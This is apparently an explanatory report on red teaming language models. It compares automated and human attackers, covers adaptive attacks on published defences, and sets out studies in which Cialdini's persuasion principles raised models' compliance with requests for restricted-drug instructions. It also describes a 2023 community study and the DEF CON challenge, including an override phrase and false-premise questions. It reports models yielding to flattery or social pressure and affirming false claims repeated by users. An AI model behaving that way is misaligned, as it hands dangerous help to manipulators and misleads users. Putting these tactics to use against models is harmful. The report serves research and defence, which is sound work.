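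These remedies don't work dependably. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a reward for diversity produced some attackers that were more successful and more varied, but it made training unstable, and other runs collapsed into very poor attackers. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tested updating the target, so that an attacker can't keep using a trick that the developer has just trained away. This delayed the narrowing, but the difference had gone by the 24th round.

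A high success rate can come from an attacker that repeats one kind of attack, so readers should also ask how varied the successful attacks were. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* recommends tracking this variety alongside the success rate.

### What developers do with the failures

The most direct use of the failures is in training. Anthropic used workers' choices between pairs of answers to train the scoring model, then used that model to train the assistant. Some failures also suggest a simpler repair. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to Gopher's training text, where it appeared 546 times. A developer could delete it before training the next model. Because repairs can cause new faults, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that teams that keep alternating between attack and defence will do better than teams that attack only once.

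After developers repair a failure, they test later versions to check that it hasn't come back, which software engineers call regression testing. OpenAI describes this practice in its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports how the company tested the model and what safeguards it has. The company ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra, then ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest in-house attackers. It also had people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, and repaired what they found.

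Human red teamers also supplied material for comparing versions. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that it gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol difficult requests, some from real use and some from red teamers. Astra handled the unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. Reporting both results matters because a model that refused everything would pass any test that measured only safety.

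Automated attackers also helped improve the filters around the model. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that intensive automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, and that the company extended its safeguards to cover more of them.

OpenAI concludes that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor. This finding has limits as evidence for a release decision, because the regression tests cover only jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about and the in-house attackers use only search methods it has thought of. It also only compares Astra with an older model. A new model that is harder to jailbreak can still be the greater risk if it can do more damage once jailbroken.

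### People or programs?

The simplest argument for automation is cost. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, matching Gopher's half a million questions with as many conversations would cost at least $750,000. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) adds that manual work is slow and needs skilled staff, while a program can test continuously. Microsoft's team found that it had too many products to test by hand. Sending the same message several hundred times to measure how often it works is also tedious for a person.

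Automation can also reduce how much disturbing material people have to read, which *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) lists as one of the reasons to automate. Somebody still has to check the cases that the judge rates as worst.

According to the same paper, the main complaint against automation is that programs find broad classes of risk but lack the grasp of context and the ethical reasoning needed to recognise harm in real life. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this problem with the language models they use as judges, which can tell whether an answer contains hate speech but are less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity.

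Finding new kinds of harm is even harder to automate, because an automated loop needs a goal before it can start. When Microsoft's team noticed that recent models had become more persuasive, they wondered whether a criminal could use one to run scams. They connected a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and showed that it could conduct a fraudulent conversation by itself. A program could now test a hundred models for this, but a person had to think of the risk first. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also argues that manual work remains critical for finding new lines of attack, and warns that automated approaches blur the difference between red teaming and benchmarking.

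Direct comparisons provide some evidence, but not enough to justify the confidence of either side. The largest, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

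This isn't decisive, because the users chose their own methods. Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more and tries harder than the average visitor, and 41% of all users never solved a single challenge. Automated sessions also averaged about 470 attempts, against 8 for manual ones, so the figures partly measure persistence. More than half of the "automated" cases included manual sessions too. The researchers, who work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site, point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. The study does show that persistence helps and that a program is good at it. One user's program failed the same challenge 613 times and solved it on the next attempt.

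Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got the opposite result. They compared an automated search with the entrants to a public competition on 29 scenarios, each of which paired a model with a defence against prompt injection. In each scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But up to 500 people tried each scenario, and the search had one run of at most 800 attempts. Only three people attempted all 29. One did slightly better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

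In 2025, a good program seems to have been roughly as effective as a good individual, and a crowd beat both. The crowd's advantage may come from variety, which the loop tends to lose. If so, many separate runs of the search might narrow the gap, as Nasr and colleagues also expect. Combining human and automated attackers also helps. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that picks from a library of attack methods. It succeeded 75% of the time with methods people had devised, 78% with methods the program had proposed, and more than 80% with both.

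All of these studies measured success at goals that somebody had already set, so they provide little evidence about the critics' best argument, that programs don't identify new kinds of harm. Nasr and colleagues looked briefly over the strategies their search had used and saw none that was completely new. That may be changing, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found a new software flaw, although finding a flaw is a different task from identifying that an answer could hurt someone.

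Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that he has lost his wages gambling, and it cheerfully explains how to increase his overdraft. The bank has no rule against this, so no judge is scoring it. A person who reads the conversation will see the problem at once. Once she describes it, a program can write a thousand variations of the conversation and measure how often the chatbot responds this way.

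*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* proposes dividing the tasks among programs, people helped by programs, and people working alone. Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025), in *DAMAGeR*, a tutorial for researchers, also recommend combining human and automated testing, and want red teamers with varied backgrounds because different experiences lead people to different failures. People influence even a fully automated test, because they write the attacker's instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how such instructions differ from those given to human testers.

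### Attackers who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

A 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues hinted at this. Anthropic had earlier found, using a fixed set of test inputs, that an introductory text about being helpful and harmless made a model much less toxic. But when people in the 2022 study could choose their own words and react to the answers, the model with the text was no harder to attack than the one without it.

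The safety researcher who retrained the bank's chatbot could make the same mistake. If she measured the improvement using the same program and the same kinds of attack, she has shown only that those attacks no longer work. She should train the program again, against the retrained chatbot, and give it enough attempts to find another approach. She should also ask some people to attack the chatbot and tell them how she changed it, because a defence that depends on secrecy may not last. Her report should give the number of attempts and the computing time as well as the success rate.

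She also needs to measure how much the defence worsens the service for honest customers. With one of the models that Nasr and colleagues tested, the filter that best resisted the automated search still failed 71% of the time, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

It is less clear what resources the imagined attacker should have. Nasr and colleagues allow a lot of computing because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't count it as truly secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that an attack should cost more than it gains. By that standard, the bank could accept a defence that a research laboratory can break but its fraudster can't. However, the fraudster doesn't have to build his own attack tool, because Microsoft's free tool PyRIT can jailbreak a model automatically, as its developers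 acknowledge.

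## Do the techniques that persuade people also work on language models, and why would they?

A fraudster who wants other customers' data can attack a bank's chatbot with a free program, but he may also be able to talk it into breaking the rules, as fraudsters have long done with bank employees. A chatbot takes requests in the same ordinary language. Psychologists spent decades finding out which ways of asking make people comply, and since 2024 several research groups have tried them on language models.

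### Seven principles of persuasion

Robert Cialdini described six principles of persuasion in his 1984 book *Influence* and later added a seventh, unity. Suppose a social engineer phones the bank's help desk to get someone else's password reset. He could use any of them:

- **Authority:** people defer to experts and officials. He says he is calling for the finance director.
- **Commitment:** people try to act consistently with what they have already said or done. He starts with a harmless question about opening hours.
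- **Liking:** people help those they like. He praises the employee's patience.
- **Reciprocity:** people return favours. He first warns her about a fault on her own account.
- **Scarcity:** people value what is running out, including time. He says the director's meeting starts in five minutes.
- **Social proof:** people do what others like them do. He says her colleagues always do this for him.
- **Unity:** people favour members of their own group. He says he used to work on the same desk.

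Experiments on people support the principles, though the results depend a good deal on circumstances. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested commitment in California in 1966 by asking householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed about two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique.

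In the same year, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience to authority in hospitals. A stranger phoned each nurse, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient twice the maximum dose on the label. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to do it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 other researchers repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew well and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the dose.

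Security researchers have found Cialdini's list a useful but imperfect guide to attacks on staff. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes how Ferreira and colleagues merged it with two other lists, one from a study of scams, which added influences such as distraction, greed and strong emotion. The result had five principles instead of seven, with commitment and reciprocity combined into one. So even in people, the seven principles are a convenient way of sorting tactics rather than seven separate mechanisms.

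### 126,000 conversations

Cialdini helped test the principles on language models. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) reported 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They made two requests that the model usually refused, one for an insult and one for instructions to make a restricted drug. They compared each persuasive message with a similar control message that lacked the persuasion. The model complied with 33.4% of the control messages and 72.1% of the persuasive ones (the 2025 account gives 33.3% and 72.0%).

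Some of the differences were very large. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Researchers used persuasion techniques to manipulate ChatGPT into breaking its own rules*, reports that the model gave the drug instructions 5% of the time in one control, but 95% when the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help. He also reports the researchers' warning that the tactics worked less well on the larger GPT-4o.

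The researchers treat that study as preliminary. In their main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The study appeared in May 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

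This time every request was for help making a regulated substance. The researchers started from US government lists, sorted the substances by type and tried each candidate on the models. They then picked six, each of a different type, that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. For each of the seven principles they wrote a persuasive message and a control of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500).

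Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows the average for each principle across all models and substances, and how the two versions differ in the examples the researchers published.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive version | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
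| Liking | The user praises the model's past explanations, instead of just mentioning them | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble over some material supplied with the request | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time appears to be running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Students are said to look into the question often | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

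Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of a model and a principle, and in 19 of them the rise was statistically significant.

### What else changed between the versions?

Chance can't explain these results, because each percentage in the table comes from 9,000 conversations and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about one and a half points. But the study used only one pair of messages for each principle, so the results measure the effect of those particular messages precisely and give very little evidence about other messages based on the same principle. Meincke and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied substantially with the wording, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles.

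The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. If each change of wording had been equally likely to raise or lower compliance, the chance of all seven raising it would have been 1 in 128 (2^7). This calculation assumes that the researchers didn't choose wordings they already expected to work. They had tried different wordings during the earlier project, so some selection is possible.

A ranking would also depend on whether one subtracts the control's compliance rate from the persuasive version's or divides by it. Commitment comes first by subtraction, but unity comes first by division, because it almost doubled compliance (45 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.96), while commitment raised it by about three-quarters (83 ÷ 47 ≈ 1.77). The two methods give different rankings because the controls started from such different levels, between 19% and 57%.

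The commitment result is also hard to interpret because the persuasive version differs from the control in more than persuasion. In the published example, the control is a single question, while the persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model fully answers a similar one. A language model predicts its next words from everything in the conversation so far, so one detailed chemical answer makes another more probable. The model may be continuing that pattern without having anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

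In both versions of the reciprocity message, the user supplied instructions for a related substance, yet the control succeeded only 24% of the time. Related chemistry in the conversation was evidently not enough, so the earlier answer may need to appear as the model's own, which would be more like commitment in people. However, the reciprocity messages also differed from the commitment messages in other ways, and a proper test would change only who appears to have written the earlier answer. Excluding the commitment pair, persuasion raised the average success rate across the other six principles by about 12 points, from roughly 34% to 46%.

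The bare question is also a useful baseline for the other principles. If the researchers used it for all six substances, as the example suggests, it worked 47% of the time. The persuasive versions for authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and unity (45%) all worked less often. The famous scientist and the sister each appear in a short invented scene, and the controls replace them with a stranger. The models complied with the sister about as often as with someone who just asked, but only half as often with the stranger. So the unity result may be mostly due to the stranger lowering compliance, not the sister raising it.

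People have concluded from the study that malicious users could manipulate models without advanced technical skills. Dolan (2026) reports this in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, and Lennart Meincke, the lead author, says much the same in Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*. The study supports this conclusion for commitment, social proof and scarcity, which worked better than the bare question. For the other four techniques, asking outright for the instructions worked slightly or considerably better. In the 2025 study, by contrast, all the persuasive requests for an insult did better than the bare request, which worked 19% of the time.

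The liking and reciprocity pairs are probably the cleanest tests of a purely social cue, because the two versions in each pair are so alike. In the liking pair, the user either mentions the model's earlier explanations or praises them. In the reciprocity pair, the user supplies the same material in both versions but claims in one to have spent more effort on it. Praise and claimed effort each raised compliance by 7 points, much less than the headline figure of 16. Even 7 points is a real weakness, though, because neither cue is much of a reason to hand over instructions for a controlled drug.

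### How far do the results carry?

The choice of substances made an effect easier to detect, because the effect of a change in wording is hard to see when a model always or never refuses a request. But the 16-point rise doesn't apply to requests that models nearly always refuse, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

Persuasion raised the overall odds of compliance (the share of requests that succeed divided by the share that fail) from 0.55 (35.3 ÷ 64.7) to 1.05 (51.3 ÷ 48.7), a factor of about 1.9. If the same factor applied to a request that succeeds 1% of the time, persuasion would raise its success rate to about 1.9%. That is an increase of less than one percentage point, but an attacker who could keep trying would need only about half as many attempts. Nobody knows whether the factor is the same for requests that rarely succeed, because the study deliberately left them out.

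A language model also rated the answers, sorting them into refusals, partial answers and full ones. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two people, where 1 would be perfect. Random mistakes by a judge usually make an effect look smaller. If the judge got one answer in ten wrong in each direction, a true rise from 30% to 50% would appear as a rise from 34% to 50%. Mistakes that occur more often in one version than in the other could exaggerate the effect. The scale also measured how specific an answer was, so a confident answer with incorrect chemistry could count as full compliance.

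Meincke and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies "below the surface of explicit reasoning", because persuasion worked even on models that reason before answering. But all three models had reasoning switched on, so the study can't show how much reasoning helped them resist. Persuasion raised compliance by less than the roughly 40 points in the 2025 study, but that study used different models and requests. A fairer comparison would run the same messages on the same models with reasoning switched off. The models sometimes recognized the persuasion, and one wrote "The user is trying to butter me up" in its reasoning.

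### Successes and failures elsewhere

Zeng and colleagues used persuasion against language models before Cialdini's group did. In their 2024 method, Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, a program rewrites a harmful request using techniques from research on persuasion. They reported that, with repeated attempts, the method succeeded with more than 92% of requests against three well-known models of the time. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks, counts forty techniques under thirteen strategies in the Zeng team's work and reduces them to six groups. One group covers threats and coercion, which Cialdini's list leaves out.

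Feffer and colleagues, however, mention in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that approaches such as the 2024 method were ineffective on the five models they wanted to attack. They give no figures and mention this only to explain why they chose a different attack. They also used different models from those in the Cialdini study and tested different harms, including loss of life. They got results only with a method that refined its messages in response to the target's answers, and even then fewer than one attack in five succeeded.

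These findings don't necessarily conflict. A persuasive phrase might make a model more likely to grant a request it already grants a third of the time, but have almost no effect on one it firmly refuses. The failure could also have come from the program that wrote the messages, since a clumsy appeal to authority doesn't fairly test whether such appeals work. Still, the remark is a reason not to assume that persuasion works on every model and every request.

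*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) is a closer comparison because it also tested Cialdini's principles on several models. Scarcity had the most influence overall, closely followed by social proof, and reciprocity had the least. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, reciprocity also ranked near the bottom, but scarcity produced one of the smaller increases, while commitment and unity produced the largest.

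The order also varied from model to model. Authority had the least influence of any principle on Llama 3 but ranked high for Gemma and Phi-4, while unity had the most influence on DeepSeek's model. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are closely related, had very different orders. A red teamer therefore can't tell from one model which principle to try first on another. If she has time for only a few hundred attempts, she would do better to spread them over all seven principles than to start with the one that ranked highest in a published table.

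### Five possible explanations

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they consider the human text in the training data the most plausible starting point for an explanation. In books and online conversations, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. In a story where someone's sister asks for help, she usually gets it. A model that predicts such text well will tend to reproduce these patterns, whether or not it has anything like the feelings behind them.

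They also suggest that later **training for agreeableness** contributes. People who rate a model's answers prefer polite and cooperative ones, and may unintentionally teach it to give way to social pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports related evidence from a test in which users kept repeating a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the claim in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses, so the highest rate was about 150 times the lowest. Since developers train their models on broadly similar human text, much of that gap probably comes from what they do afterwards. But agreeing that a square has five sides is a different failure from giving out forbidden instructions. If agreeableness were the main cause, praise should also work particularly well, but it was among the weakest methods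 in the 2026 study.

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a more general explanation of jailbreaks in 2023, based on a conflict between helpfulness and refusal. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones. When a request lies near the boundary between the two, a small change, social or not, can tip the answer either way. This fits the results of the 2025 study, in which the controls for the insult succeeded between 2% and 90% of the time, although none was meant to be persuasive.

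The control that reached 90% is especially hard to reconcile with the principle of social proof, because it included the claim that only 8% of other models had complied, which should have discouraged the model. Replacing 8% with 92% raised compliance only from 90% to 96%. Both versions also presented the insult as part of a study and included an assurance that the user didn't mind, and those reassurances seem to account for most of the compliance.

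Role-play might also explain some of the results. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. The published examples for authority, liking, social proof and unity all cast the model as a chemistry student, so it may produce what a student would say to a sister, with little regard for who is really typing. But an invented scene can't be the whole explanation, because the unity message for the insult request in the 2025 study didn't have one. The user told the model that it felt like family, and compliance rose from 2% to 47%.

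A less psychological possibility is that some of the cues are evidence about the purpose of the request. A question that students often discuss in their courses is more likely to be innocent than one from a suspicious stranger. A pharmacist who answers a doctor's question but refuses a passer-by is using relevant information. If she makes a mistake, it is not checking that the caller is a doctor. In the 2026 study, cues that gave no information about the request's purpose (praise, effort and hurry) raised compliance by 7 to 9 points, while authority, social proof and unity raised it by 10 to 22. The study used only one pair of messages per principle, so this difference could easily be a coincidence.

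More than one of these explanations may be right. For example, a model could learn a pattern from human text, and later training could strengthen it. Each explanation still suggests an experiment that could count for or against it.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Give a plain language model, before any later training, the same pairs of messages | It already gives a helpful reply a higher probability after the persuasive version |
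| Training for agreeableness | Test successive versions of one model as its training proceeds | The effect appears or grows once people start rating its answers |
| Conflict between helpfulness and refusal | Compare persuasion with changes of wording that have no social meaning, on requests ranging from rarely to usually refused | Both kinds of change work, and both work best on borderline requests |
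| Role-play | Use the same cue with and without an invented scene | The effect largely depends on the scene |
| Evidence about the request | Vary how flattering or impressive a cue is separately from what it implies about the user's purpose | Only the implied purpose makes much difference |

Outsiders could do some of this now, because developers of downloadable models often release a plain version alongside the trained one. The plain version rarely refuses, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to different replies instead of counting refusals. Only the developers can test the intermediate versions of most commercial models.

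All of these experiments would also need more messages. If fifty people each wrote a pair for every principle, without seeing how the models responded, researchers could treat the wordings as a sample and estimate how much they vary. Including the bare question every time would also help. Running each version 20 times on one model, with 50 pairs for each of seven principles, would take 14,000 conversations (50 × 7 × 2 × 20), a ninth of the number in the 2026 study.

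The explanations suggest different fixes. If the model is responding to false evidence about who is asking, the bank could connect it to a system that checks identities. If the problem comes from training the model to be agreeable, the developer would have to change what that training rewards. Teaching the model to recognise stories about a sister would help little in either case.

### Is "persuasion" the right word?

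Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour they found "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour although the model isn't human. They add that language models lack subjective experience and understanding. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* recommends treating each model as a "distinct agent" with its own persuasion profile.

Some professional red teamers go further and profile the model. In *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives*, Hart reports that the founder of Mindgard, an AI red-teaming company, compares this work to interrogating a suspect. Mindgard says that praise and flattery led Anthropic's Claude to offer forbidden material that nobody had asked for. Hart suggests that the model's helpful personality may be a vulnerability.

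In the 2026 experiment, praise made a difference of only 7 points. Both results could be right, because an interrogator can adapt to each answer, while the experiment repeated a fixed message. But a demonstration can't establish that flattery was the cause unless someone also tries the same conversation without it, because the tester's persistence might have been enough.

Critics object that such language attributes a mind to what is only a statistical model. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Weil retells in a profile of Bender. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other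 islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller argue that skill with the form of language isn't evidence that a system understands what the words mean. If they are right, a model that answers the sister and refuses the stranger hasn't been persuaded.

The two sides are closer on consciousness than their vocabulary suggests, since Meincke and colleagues don't claim that models are conscious. They disagree more about whether psychology is a good guide to what a model will do next, and the evidence on that is mixed. Psychology suggested seven techniques to test, and a researcher who thought only about probabilities might never have thought to compare a sister with a stranger. All seven techniques raised compliance in the tests.

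Other predictions that would be natural to make about a person fit language models poorly. Hedrih reports that some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, whereas a person worn down by repetition might be expected to give in and stay convinced. A small promise still affected Freedman and Fraser's householders two weeks later, but a chatbot without memory carries nothing from one conversation into the next. The psychological view also gives no reason to try attacks that would mean nothing to a person, such as those researchers calculate from a model's internal numbers.

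The word "parahuman" can also lead readers to conclude more than the experiments show. Meincke and colleagues suggest that honest users might get better work out of a model by giving it clear goals and encouragement, as a thoughtful manager would a colleague. That may be true, but the 2025 study didn't test it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, and the 2026 study measured only compliance with requests for regulated substances.

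Researchers can describe a language model's bad behaviour in conversation without using psychology or assuming anything about motives. *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026) describes a mathematical model, published by a group at George Washington University, that predicts when a conversation will lead a language model to behave badly. But a red teamer still has to decide what to type, and research on persuasion is a good source of ideas.

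How people describe the problem matters most when someone has to fix it. If the furniture shop's managers think of their assistant as a gullible employee, they may try to make it more suspicious and then trust it with refunds again. If they think of it as a program whose answers shift with the wording, they are more likely to have the refund software check with the manager directly. A red teamer can help by reporting what she changed and what happened separately from her view of the cause. For instance, she could report that compliance rose from 23% to 45% when a sister replaced a stranger.

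## Who does the work, and how do they learn it?

Red teamers use a psychologist's method when they compare a model's responses to prompts about a sister and about a stranger, and a security engineer's when they check which accounts the refund software will pay. Few people have trained in both fields. Professional red teamers came from penetration testing, psychology, research and elsewhere, and some started in their spare time.

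### The first enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues wanted to find out what people thought they were doing when they attacked ChatGPT in its first weeks. They approached those who posted most about it online, and ended each interview by asking who else they should speak to. This method suits a small group with no membership list, although it tends to lead to people who already know one another. The 28 interviewees, half of whom had a postgraduate degree, included a penetration tester, an inventory worker at a cannabis farm, an artist and a game designer.

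The researchers used grounded theory, a method from sociology that starts without a hypothesis and builds a theory from what people say. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, just under an hour per person, and marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 different tags. They then sorted the tags into 16 groups and worked out how the groups were related. They stopped recruiting when new interviews added little to the groups. One of the first interviewees later joined the researchers to help with the analysis.

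The resulting theory defines red teaming of language models by five traits:

- It seeks limits. Red teamers try to get a model to do what its creators did not want.
- It is not malicious.
- It is manual, meaning that people write the attacks.
- It is a team effort, even among strangers, because people borrow and adapt one another's attacks and give credit for them.
- It takes an "alchemist mindset". Red teamers mix things together without knowing why some of the mixtures work. One compared it to hacking at something with a machete.

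Two of these traits come partly from the design of the study. The researchers spoke only to people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. They also chose to study attacks written by hand, although programs that wrote attacks already existed. The researchers chose the name "red teaming" too. Only four interviewees used it, while six called the activity prompt engineering and others preferred words such as "spellcasting". The five traits describe a particular community well, but they aren't enough to define red teaming.

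Most interviewees red-teamed models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. Others wanted attention online, or a job. Several doubted that the offensive answers reported in newspapers were the worst problem, and the harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and break-ins through any system that takes in text. The interviews also suggested that the effort needed to make a model misbehave matters more for some harms than for others. Someone who provokes a chatbot for twenty turns is unlikely to be shocked when it insults him, but a chatbot that gives away private data after twenty turns is still dangerous.

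Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into five families, containing 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Language strategies change the form of a request. Rhetorical strategies use argument and manipulation. "Possible worlds" strategies describe a setting with different rules, and fictionalising strategies borrow existing genres and characters. Stratagems use knowledge of how the program works. Only the rhetorical family is persuasion in the ordinary sense, though many of the messages that Cialdini's group tested also included invented scenes.

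### How well does the study describe the work today?

The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal teams for attacking language models barely existed. Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot and say that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. They expected the broader strategies to last longer and point out that later classifications by other researchers mostly overlap with theirs.

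Working habits have probably changed more. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Few kept proper records, though many thought they should. These habits don't suit a company that has to repeat a test after fixing a problem, or a tester who has to build a realistic environment before testing an agent (a system that uses a model to browse websites or take other actions for a user).

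NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* still uses the five traits, but it isn't independent evidence that they have lasted, because Leon Derczynski, who co-wrote the earlier study, works at NVIDIA.

The sample was also mostly male, with 24 of the 28 participants saying they were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. They suggest that tinkering with technology appeals to fewer women, and leave the question to future research. It is at least as likely that some of those who declined did not want to discuss their online activity with strangers. Either way, although the study is a good guide to how a group of enthusiasts thought, it is weak evidence of what other people would try or which answers they would find harmful.

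### Today's red teamers

Several large developers besides Microsoft have their own teams. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a newsletter item from 2023, describes one at Google. NVIDIA has two teams, which check its models and its infrastructure, and says it postpones a release if a model does badly. It divides the work into security and content red teaming, much as the disagreement over the term does. Security red teamers look for ways to attack data and systems, and typically need a traditional security background. Content red teamers look for answers that break the rules set for the model, and need lawyers, ethics specialists or other experts to help judge how much a failure matters.

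Other companies, such as Scale AI, sell testing as a service. Scale AI's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends that testers and client agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, because the same tool can protect a network or break into one. Testers score the request separately from the answer, so a model that refuses to help a legitimate security engineer also fails. Cybersecurity specialists then judge whether the program the model wrote is dangerous. The advice comes from a company that sells testing, but the separate scores are a good idea that other testers could easily copy.

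Some red teamers are chosen for their knowledge of a subject and may never have attacked a computer. OpenAI hired outside researchers to test GPT-4 before its release, and they got it to produce racial stereotypes, made-up Farsi words and recipes for chemical weapons. Testers need to know chemistry to tell whether a recipe would work, and Farsi to notice that a word doesn't exist. Testers have since included clinicians and faith leaders.

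Governments also take part. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models itself, and it joined its American counterpart, CAISI, in analysing a public contest in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. NIST, which houses CAISI, values such contests because human attackers give a better idea of how a defence will hold up against real adversaries. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (IMDA, 2026) describes an exercise run by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. IMDA's first such exercise, in late 2024, had people from nine Asian countries look for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The latest had more than 80 people from 14 countries look for leaks of private data.

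The remaining red teamers are contestants and hobbyists, and many are both. In 2023, one interviewee in the study by Inie and colleagues thought the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. Three years later, one contest platform's chat server had about 15,000 members, though joining a server takes much less effort than attacking a model.

### Learning in public

The largest early exercise took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and the conference's AI Village organised it. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers that supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each contestant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The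 three winners each received a graphics processor.

According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 contestants held 17,469 conversations, about eight each, with a total of 164,208 messages. They submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, about one for every six or seven conversations. SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 US states.

ITPro Today reports how the judges ruled:

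| What contestants tried to get | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| "Overcorrection", such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise a majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

More than half of the submissions that aimed to extract a hidden credit card number or gain control of a fictional company's network also succeeded. These percentages probably overstate the chance that a given message will work, because contestants chose what to submit and presumably left out most of their failures.

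For people learning the work, the more useful result is which methods succeeded. Telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times contestants tried it. They did much better with questions that contained a mistake. One asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot answered as if this were true, although Qatar produces little iron. People often make such mistakes innocently. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-wrote the organisers' report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' false beliefs.

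Her co-authors included staff from Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reprints their statement that they worked independently. They showed the report to the companies before publishing it.

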